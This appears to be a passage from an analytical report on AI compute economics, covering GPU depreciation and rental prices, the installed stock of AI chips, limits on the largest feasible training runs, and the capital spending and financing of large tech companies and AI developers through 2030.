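Cooper and Usvyatsky point out that a useful life in the accounts is an estimate of how long a particular company will use its equipment. Two companies can therefore correctly use different figures for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the purchase price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the gap in annual depreciation between short and long schedules.

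Cooper adds that managers have a reason to estimate useful lives realistically, because overlong estimates lead to visible losses later. Amazon took charges of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early. He thinks US accounting rules are a bigger problem because, unlike international rules, they don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately.

Usvyatsky doesn't think long depreciation schedules amount to fraud, but she doesn't defend six years for GPUs either. Between 2022 and 2024, Amazon and Alphabet lengthened their schedules for whole fleets of servers, many of which held mostly general-purpose processors. They then kept the schedule as GPUs made up more of those fleets. She expects companies that depreciate GPUs over six years to follow Amazon and shorten the period.

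An old chip can still be worth keeping if its owner can use it for other work. An H100 no longer suits the largest training runs, but 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, lists real-time inference, training of small and medium-sized models, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) among its current uses. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) says the H100 can still give the best performance for the price in some training work. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that the almost ten-year-old V100 can run some medium-sized language models, and that buyers have started to pay extra for the version with more memory. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

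Contract renewals support this reply. In November 2025, a16z's *Charts of the Week* relayed CoreWeave's report that H100 customers were renewing at only 5% below their original price. By the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis had seen customers renew H100 contracts at the same rate as two or three years before, with some of the new contracts running through 2028. Some customers were therefore paying the full original rate for chips at the age when Burry expects them to have lost their economic value.

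Rental prices are a better test than either side's claims, since many of these sources have money at stake. CoreWeave rents out chips, a16z (the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz) invests in AI companies, and SemiAnalysis sells rental data and arranges some rentals. On the other side, Burry is a short seller, according to 정, meaning an investor who profits when share prices fall.

### What H100 and A100 rents show

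When the H100 arrived in March 2023, it rented for about $4.70 an hour and at times for over $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, which describes the price collapse that followed. Later figures come from several indices, including one from Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing. The most recent are in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

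| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | about $4.70 | starting rate | Latent Space |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | hourly cloud rate on Ornn | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
| Late November 2026 | $2.95 | implied rental price | EconoTimes |

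The indices measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. In the same week of October, neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53. The indices even moved in opposite directions in early 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* says that H100 rents on Ornn fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis recorded a steep rise in one-year contract rates.

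Until October 2025, the figures fit the critics' account fairly well. The rent fell from $4.70 to $1.70 in just over two and a half years, or about 33% a year, the same rate at which the cost of computing falls in Epoch AI's price-performance trend. At that rate, the rent would have reached about $1.10 by November 2026, but it was more than two and a half times that.

Even the October 2025 low in H100 rents doesn't support a life of two to three years. If rents had fallen 27% a year from then on, and power, space and upkeep cost an assumed 50 cents an hour, the H100 would have covered its running costs for another 3.9 years. At $1 an hour, it would have done so for another 1.7 years, which would have taken the oldest H100s past the age of four. Starting from the November 2026 rent, the same calculation gives 5.6 more years at 50 cents an hour and 3.4 at $1.

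A100 rents have held up too, although a six-year depreciation schedule would by now have written off the oldest chips entirely. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October 2026, citing a16z's analysis of Ornn data, that A100s cost more to rent than in January and that H100 rents had risen 35%. Every model in the analysis rented for 9% to 143% more than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. The Russian report gives 9% as the A100's rise since January, but it seems to have confused that rise with the gap between rents and the depreciation schedule.

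Chinese prices allow a direct check on the replacement rule. Shanghai Metals Market's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000* lists both rents and sale prices for eight-chip servers. In late September 2026, an A100 server in the Yangtze River Delta rented for 37,500 yuan a month and an H100 server for 82,500 yuan. An A100 is rated at 400 watts and an H100 at 700, so seven A100 servers use roughly as much power as four H100 servers. Replacing the seven with the four would bring in about 810,000 yuan more a year. But the H100 servers would cost 12.8 million yuan at the quoted 3.21 million each, and owning them for a year would cost 2.2 million yuan even if prices stayed flat, so it makes more sense to keep the A100s running. The owner could recover much of the purchase price by selling the A100s, but the buyer would presumably keep running them.

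Buyers who paid these same prices must have expected chips to lose value slowly. A year's rent was 31% to 39% of a server's sale price, below the 44% needed to cover ownership if prices fell 27% a year. After 17% for interest and failures, the rent leaves 14% to 22% for running costs and any fall in value. US export restrictions weaken this evidence, however, because they make such chips unusually scarce in China. Shanghai Metals Market also warned, in *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, that a single quoted sale price doesn't represent the market.

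H100s look more vulnerable to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In late November 2026, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and an H100 for $2.95. Seven B200s have the same rated power as ten H100s. If rents stayed at those levels, each B200 would earn about $46,000 a year more than the H100s it displaced. If owning a B200 costs 44% of its purchase price each year, the swap would pay up to a price of about $106,000 per B200, including its share of the server. Owners have struggled to make that swap because the new chips were hard to get. SemiAnalysis wrote in the spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online by August or September. 聯合新聞網's *Google晶片版圖再下一城！* reported in December that CoreWeave had largely sold out, with orders running into 2027.

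The high rents of 2026 are therefore evidence of a shortage as much as of long-lived chips. SemiAnalysis itself says that higher rents extend the economic life of existing GPUs. If Blackwell and Rubin chips became plentiful and kept improving, H100 rents could start falling by a third a year again. Six years would still be a defensible life for many H100s, but one year of high rents during a shortage isn't enough to prove it.

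High rents also don't prove that the chips were a good investment, as Rajgopal stresses. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter. Its operating profit for that quarter was $207 million, only a quarter of its interest bill, and the short seller Jim Chanos puts its pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%. Its adjusted figures imply about $1.9 billion of depreciation and amortisation in the quarter. If the equipment lasted half as long as the accounts assume, that charge would roughly double, turning its adjusted operating profit of $379 million into a loss of about $1.5 billion.

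Burry's argument depends on obsolescence, so it would be much weaker if chips stopped improving, even after the shortage ended. With plenty of chips available at flat prices, competition would push rents down to the cost of owning and running a new one. For a $30,000 chip in constant use, that is about $1.08 an hour, made up of 58 cents for ownership and the assumed 50 cents for running costs. At that rent, an old H100 would still earn about twice what it costs to run, so its owner would have little reason to switch it off before it failed.

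## How far could the installed stock carry training runs?

Keeping old chips running would enlarge the stock, but the gain would depend on how fast buyers had been acquiring new ones.

### How growth and lifetime set the stock

Suppose that purchases of computing power grow at a steady exponential rate and that every chip stays in service for exactly L years. The stock is then everything that buyers acquired in the last L years:

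stock = yearly purchases × (1 − e^(−gL)) / g

Yearly purchases are the current rate of buying, in H100e per year. The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 3.3-fold growth gives g = 1.19. L is the number of years until a chip fails or its owner retires it. If purchases don't grow, the stock is L years of purchases.

Doubling chip lifetime from L to 2L multiplies the installed stock by 1 + e^(−gL). The table shows the result for chips that last eight years instead of four.

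| Yearly growth in purchases | Extra stock from doubling the life |
|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (world compute since 2022) | 0.8% |
| 1.8-fold (2025's growth at a flat price) | 10% |
| 35% | 30% |
| 20–26% (calculated growth of the EUV fleet) | 40–48% |
| 5% | 82% |
| none | 100% |

If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the past year's purchases make up 70% of it, and chips more than four years old make up less than 1%. The real figures are close to this. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of all the Nvidia computing power ever sold about four years after their introduction.

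Longer chip lifetimes therefore matter only some time after growth has slowed, because the table's figures hold only if purchases have grown at the same pace for at least eight years. On the slow path for wafers, purchases would grow by about a quarter a year in 2029 and 2030. But chips sold before 2026 would make up only about 7% of the 2030 stock, so keeping them beyond their fifth year would add little by then. The large gains would come in the 2030s, when the much larger purchases of the late 2020s reached the same age.

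### If purchases stopped growing

The stock keeps growing for years after purchases level off. Suppose purchases grow 3.3-fold a year for a long time and then stay constant. When they level off, buyers are acquiring chips at a yearly rate of about 1.2 times the entire stock, and very few chips are old enough to retire. The table shows the stock as a multiple of its size at that moment.

| Years after the freeze | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 10 years |
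|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The stock levels off at about six times its starting size if chips last five years, and at about twelve times if they last ten. Chip lifetime makes almost no difference for the first three years. In both cases, annual growth slows from 2.2-fold in the first year to about 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

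The sixfold and twelvefold figures are near the top of what a freeze could give, for several reasons:

- They assume that buyers keep up the rate they had reached on the last day of growth. If purchases fell back to the average rate of the preceding year, the stock would rise 1.7-fold in the first year and level off at about 3.5 times its starting size with five-year lives, or 7 times with ten-year lives.
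- They assume fast growth until the freeze. If growth had already slowed to 1.8-fold a year, the stock would level off at only 3.1 or 5.9 times its starting size.
- They assume that no chip fails early. If 5% failed each year and owners retired the rest at ten years, the twelvefold rise would shrink to just under tenfold.

If buyers acquired 25 million H100e every year, the 2026 figure on both wafer paths, they would have a stock of 125 million after five years or 250 million after ten. The slow path reaches about 300 million by the end of 2030. Even at the modest rates that factories could sustain, growth in purchases adds more computing than long lifetimes do.

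### Who owns the stock and who uses it

No single company can use the whole stock to train one model. The five largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the total, with its own TPUs providing almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

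The companies that train the largest models often own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. Google and Meta own large fleets, but Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to recommend posts and advertisements. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each leading developer used in December 2025 for research, training and answering users. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 16 million H100e in operation.

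| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

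The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operating stock. If the operating stock is 12 million, the lower estimate, the developers used about half of it.

OpenAI's figures are the most reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI converts power into computing by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, then dividing by the power each server draws. This gives a rise from about 103,000 H100e to 1.7 million in two years. A separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives almost the same result for 2025 (1.64 million) but about a third more for 2024. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies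 divide their chips.

Developers use most of their computing for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

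Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs took 12.3% of spending on research and development computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of the arithmetic is probably higher, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. The estimates also have wide margins of error, and about 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model whose cost Denain and Wu had to guess.

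### The largest run the stock would allow

The compute of a training run on any part of this stock is share × stock × utilisation × duration, as set out at the start of the analysis. The next table assumes 100 days, 20% utilisation and a peak of 10^15 operations a second for each H100e, so each H100e does about 1.7×10^21 operations in the run. The earlier estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run at about 5×10^26 FLOP, used the same assumptions.

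The best-documented stock is the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. Multiplying that by the 2.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 gives about 42 million at the end of 2026. The last column uses the slow path's 300 million.

| Share of stock | End of 2025 (16 million) | End of 2026 (about 42 million) | End of 2030, slow path (about 300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
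| 5% | 1.4×10^27 (3 × Grok 4) | 3.6×10^27 (7 ×) | 2.6×10^28 (52 ×) |
| 20% | 5.5×10^27 (11 ×) | 1.5×10^28 (29 ×) | 1.0×10^29 (207 ×) |
| 50% | 1.4×10^28 (28 ×) | 3.6×10^28 (73 ×) | 2.6×10^29 (518 ×) |

Developers have published little about the training of closed models since early 2025, so some newer model may have used more compute than Grok 4 did. The multiples are therefore upper limits on how much room remained. They are also proportional to utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training, which would make the multiples anywhere from a quarter lower to three-quarters higher.

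For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from the results, Denain and Wu assume at most 20% utilisation, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. A run with a large share of reinforcement learning would therefore do less arithmetic on the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. On these settings, such a run would need about 115 million H100e, nearly 40% of the slow path's stock. Epoch AI's analysis implied only about 22 million, because it assumed that each chip would do around five times as much work. A developer could close the gap by combining three changes. Training on 8-bit numbers would double the speed of an H100, and the major laboratories already use them widely, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Raising utilisation to 35% would increase the work per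 chip by another factor of 1.75, and running for 150 days instead of 100 would increase it by a factor of 1.5. Without such changes, a run of that size looks out of reach on the slow path, since it would also need 64 to 77 GW of power.

### Competition from paying users and experiments

At the end of 2025, 5% of the operating stock was 800,000 H100e, almost half of what OpenAI used in total and nearly as much as the roughly 900,000 it devoted to research and development. A 20% share was 3.2 million H100e, more than OpenAI and Anthropic used together and about as much as Google had running across all its businesses. A 50% share was more than the five leading developers used in total.

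A developer can put much of its fleet on one training run for a few months, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, starting around May 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew smoothly during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e by the middle of the year, so the run used between a fifth and a half of the fleet. In late 2025, a 100-day run on 800,000 H100e, or 5% of the world's stock, would have used about 13% of a year's computing at OpenAI's fleet size. By comparison, the final runs of all its released models took about 7% of its 2024 compute spending, so such a run would have been a large but conceivable commitment.

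Demand from paying users makes it harder to commit chips to training. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and roughly half in 2025. Every chip that a developer moves from inference to training stops earning revenue, and revenue was growing fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the stock of chips were frozen, more users would leave less computing for training, unless software let each chip serve more of them.

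Experiments are also hard to cut, because they tell a developer which design is worth a large run. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip some of them by copying what works, which may explain MiniMax's higher share for final runs, though Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern. A developer can also decide that a bigger run isn't the best use of its chips. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously scaled up training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation. That left OpenAI with a lot of compute relative to the size of the run.

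Developers can increase their share of the installed stock by renting more chips, even from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with around 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than the world's capacity. They can keep outpacing world capacity only until they use most of the stock.

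### Links between sites

The chips are also spread across many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so the average tracked site has about 0.5% of it, though the largest have much more. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and about 470,000 at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Sites planned by Google and Meta would reach 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million in January 2028.

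The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled about every seven months, roughly as fast as the world's stock. The largest site has therefore kept a steady share of about 3%, and the biggest training run that fits in one site has grown at a similar pace. Without better chips, the largest site might grow more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that from 2019 to early 2025, the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. If only the number of chips kept growing at that rate, the largest site would grow more slowly than purchases, which rise 1.8-fold a year. Even the largest sites don't always serve a single developer; Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

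Any run on more than about 3% of the stock would therefore have to span several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. At the end of each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model, average them and start the next step from the same version. Splitting one copy between sites would be much harder because its parts exchange data continuously.

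A full set of changes to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form. A link of 10 terabits a second would carry that in about 1.6 seconds. If each step took 10 seconds of computing and the chips waited for the changes to arrive, they would be idle about 14% of the time. Distance matters much less than the capacity of the link, because light needs only about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

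Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site take several steps between exchanges. With one exchange every ten steps, the idle time in this example falls below 2%. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model may learn less from the same arithmetic. A faster link avoids that loss, but somebody has to build it, and a failure at any site can hold up all the others.

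Reinforcement learning spreads across sites more easily. Much of the work is running the current model on many separate problems, and these jobs don't need to communicate with one another. The sites have to send back finished attempts and occasionally receive an updated model. As developers spend more of their training on reinforcement learning, distant sites become more useful, although low chip utilisation during this work offsets part of the gain.

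Large runs also stop more often. At the per-chip interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 800,000 H100s would be interrupted unexpectedly about every four minutes. The developer would need software that replaces a failed chip within seconds and continues without restarting the whole run. Failures were recently a problem even at small scale. Meta's engineers couldn't train an earlier model, OPT, on 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time without fixing failures by hand (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022, *The longest training run*).

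### Old and new chips in one run

A stock that owners keep for ten years contains several generations of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about three Nvidia Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, and that each Blackwell counted as about 2.5 H100e. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the rest went to Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs.

When chips train a model together, each usually has to wait for the slowest to finish its part of a step. If the developer gave OpenAI's Hopper and Blackwell chips equal amounts of work, the Blackwells would sit idle for 60% of each step, and the combined fleet would do only about 62% of the work it could. The developer can avoid most of this loss by giving each Blackwell about 2.5 times as much data per step, if its memory can hold it. Combining chips from different makers is also difficult, because engineers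 have to write and tune software separately for each maker's chips, and small differences in how the chips round numbers make errors harder to find.

For these reasons, a developer would probably get more from an old chip by giving it separate work. Older accelerators can run inference and small training jobs, or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which frees the newest chips for the largest run. This indirect help stops growing once all the newer chips are working on that run.

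A stall in chip progress would gradually make it easier to mix chips of different ages in a cluster. If a chip bought in 2032 were no better than one bought in 2028, factories could keep making the same design, and a developer could add new chips to a cluster without slowing any of them down. The remaining differences between chips would come mostly from competing manufacturers and from chips made before the stall.

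Developers can also add hardware to a run that has already started. Sevilla and colleagues describe how a developer could pause a run, save the model and the training state, and resume on new equipment. Epoch AI likewise thinks developers could add newly bought chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

### How long a run is worth continuing

A longer run does more arithmetic on the same chips, but it delays the finished model. Sevilla and colleagues consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants the most computing by a deadline. Waiting before buying chips gives better hardware but leaves less time to use it. If price-performance grows at the continuous rate g_H, waiting is worthwhile only while the time left exceeds 1 / g_H. Better training methods also reward waiting, because a developer usually fixes the method when the run begins. Writing g_S for the rate at which those methods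 improve, the best length is:

length = 1 / (g_H + g_S)

Epoch AI's more recent estimates are that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and training methods 3-fold, which gives a best run length of 8.6 months. If price-performance stopped improving (g_H = 0), the best length would rise to 10.9 months. This is only 27% longer, because better methods were already the main reason not to run for longer. The 10.9-month figure depends heavily on how fast methods improve, which is uncertain. Across Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year, the best length with no hardware improvement falls from 17 months to less than 7.

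A developer who adds chips during the run has a further reason to start late, because the final months, when it has the most chips, provide most of the computing. The fuller formula of Sevilla and colleagues gives the best length at a flat price as ln(1 + g_I / g_S) / g_I, where g_I is the growth rate of spending on chips. The best length is 8.7 months if spending grows 1.8-fold a year, and it approaches 10.9 months as spending growth falls to zero. A freeze in purchases would therefore encourage longer runs.

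Training methods might also improve more slowly in a freeze, because developers find better ones by running experiments on the same chips. Slower improvement would make the optimal run even longer. But Sevilla and colleagues say that uncertainty pushes developers towards shorter runs, because they don't want to commit their chips to a plan that may soon be outdated. A longer run also takes more chip time away from users and experiments. On a fixed number of chips, a run of 10.9 months takes 3.3 times as much as a run of 100 days.

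These limits allow a rough estimate for the freeze case, starting from the end of 2025. With the settings used above, a run on 5% of the operating stock for 10.9 months would use about 9 times as much compute as Grok 4. If the stock then grew sixfold over five years, the largest run could reach about 55 times Grok 4's compute. That is average growth of 2.2-fold a year, compared with the recent trend of 4.2-fold, which would have produced the same increase in less than three years. If chips lasted ten years, the stock would grow by another 70% between the fifth year and the tenth. After that, a larger run would need a larger share of the world's chips.

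## What would it cost, and would the price stay flat?

The freeze case assumes that buyers spend the same amount on chips every year. If the price of computing stays flat and they want to buy more each year, their spending has to grow as fast as their purchases.

### The bill to 2030

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for the year, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. After their autumn results, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their full-year plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, almost unchanged, and counted more than $210 billion of capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

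On both wafer paths, buyers worldwide acquire about 25 million H100e in 2026. Dividing the four companies' capex by that number gives about $29,000 per H100e, close to the $28,000 implied by Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. The two figures agree partly by chance, because the four companies' capex also covers ordinary servers and warehouses, while other buyers acquire a substantial share of the accelerators.

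The table extends this spending in two ways, both at a flat price. In the first, capex keeps growing 77% a year, close to the 1.8-fold annual growth of the fast wafer path. In the second, it grows at the same rate as the slow path's output. The shares assume world output of about $120 trillion in 2026, growing 5% a year in current dollars.

| Year | Capex growing 77% a year | Share of world output | Capex on the slow wafer path | Share of world output |
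|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | $1.9 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% | $2.9 trillion | 2.0% |

Four companies would be spending nearly 5% of world output. Individual countries have put larger shares of their own output into a single technology, but not for long. Railway building took roughly 7% of British output at its peak in 1847, by common estimates, and that boom lasted only a few years. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had combined revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). At that pace, their annual revenue is about $2.6 trillion, little more than a third of the 2030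 cost on the first path.

Past spending on computing is a discouraging precedent. According to an Epoch AI essay on AI spending, US spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash. By early 2025, spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP. Epoch AI suggests that consumers had most of the computers and phones they could use, so cheaper hardware no longer led them to spend more in total.

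The same essay argues that AI could escape this pattern because it could replace labour. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so if AI could do all human work, employers would have reason to raise spending on computing about 100-fold. On that view $7 trillion is modest, since it would be about 8% of the world's wages in 2030 if wages were the same share of GDP everywhere as in the US. But investors would have to spend most of the money before they knew whether AI could do the work.

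### How the four companies pay

Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for their capex with operating cash, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and brought in $498 billion of operating cash, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Since then, capex has grown 93% and operating cash 24%.

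Three of the four now spend more than they take in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow (operating cash minus capex) of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's stayed positive at $18.6 billion. Alphabet and Meta have also stopped buying back their own shares, a saving they can make only once. They spent more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

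The rest has to come from investors. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects tech companies' debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and that Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

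On these figures, capex of $1.3 trillion in 2027 looks possible. If the four companies' operating cash is about $660 billion in 2026 and keeps growing 24% a year, it will reach about $820 billion in 2027. Adding $400 billion of debt and $180 billion of new securities gives $1.4 trillion. In 2028, operating cash would be about $1 trillion, so capex of $2.3 trillion would leave a gap of about $1.3 trillion, three times the borrowing that Goldman expects for 2027. From operating cash alone, the four companies could spend about $1.6 trillion in 2030, roughly half of what the slow path costs.

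Forecasts for 2027 already fall short of 77% growth. Fitzgerald thinks spending of $1 trillion is likely, which would be 37% growth. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion, or 59% growth, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. That implies operating cash of about $1 trillion, 50% more than in 2026, so the bank must expect much faster growth in income or count more companies.

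Investors have started to object to the spending. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The editorial argues that even four very profitable companies can no longer fund this spending internally, but it also reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company can fund its plan and that he expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

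Revenue would still have to grow many times over to cover this spending. Google depreciates servers over six years and data centres over seven to 40, and spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking. With that split, if servers last six years and buildings 20, repaying the purchases at 10% interest costs about 19% of their price each year. By the end of 2030, repayments on everything bought since the start of 2026 would reach about $2.9 trillion a year on the first path, or $1.7 trillion on the slow path, before electricity and staff. Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses together now have revenue of about $310 billion a year.

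### What AI developers can pay

Much of that revenue has to come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent most of their chips. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it filed to list its shares. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter.

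Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in that quarter, up from $0.40 in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least 66% of its computing spending went to training, research and internal use. The company could therefore pay for a growing research programme out of sales, but it signed its contracts on the assumption of far more growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so sales would need to rise by about half just to match the cost of those five deals.

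Anthropic redacted its total computing commitments, so nobody outside the company knows the figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares two estimates that measure different things. Reuters put planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, with about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. MarketWatch's $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never make. Both are several times the $131 billion that thezvi says the company has on hand.

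OpenAI's plans rely partly on Nvidia's credit. Nvidia has provided $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds that give it a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Such support lets customers spend more than lenders would otherwise allow, but it concentrates the risk in Nvidia. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia could lose a large customer and owe money on the campus at the same time.

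### How much would a profit-seeking company spend?

Even a company that could raise the money would have to decide whether a bigger model was worth it. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, modelled a single company that trains a large language model and sells its output by the token. The company chooses the model's size n (in parameters), the amount of training data d (in tokens) and the number of tokens t that it sells:

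profit = t × (ω f(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt) / E

The first part is revenue. Customers pay more for a model of higher quality q, and the price falls as the company sells more tokens. The constants ω and δ set the strength of these two effects. The second part is cost. Training a model of size n on an amount of data d takes about 6nd FLOP, serving t tokens to customers takes about 2nt FLOP, and a dollar buys E FLOP. Quality is the smaller of a·n^α and b·d^β, so the company has to raise model size and data together to improve it. Both exponents are about 0.3, so quality rises much more slowly than size. Better training methods raise a and b.

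The answer depends heavily on f, the function that converts quality into what customers will pay. Hao and Merrill describe its shape with a number γ. At γ = −1, what customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. At γ = 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each equal improvement adds less than the last.

They took annual growth rates from Epoch AI: 5-fold for training compute, 1.37-fold for FLOP per dollar, and 3-fold for the efficiency of training methods. From these they calculated upper bounds on how fast the most profitable level of training spending can grow. The last row of the table is calculated from the same rates.

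| Yearly growth in training expenditure | Hardware improves 1.37-fold a year | Hardware stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound at γ = −1 | 7.6× | 4.7× |
| Upper bound at γ = 0 | 4.1× | 3.0× |
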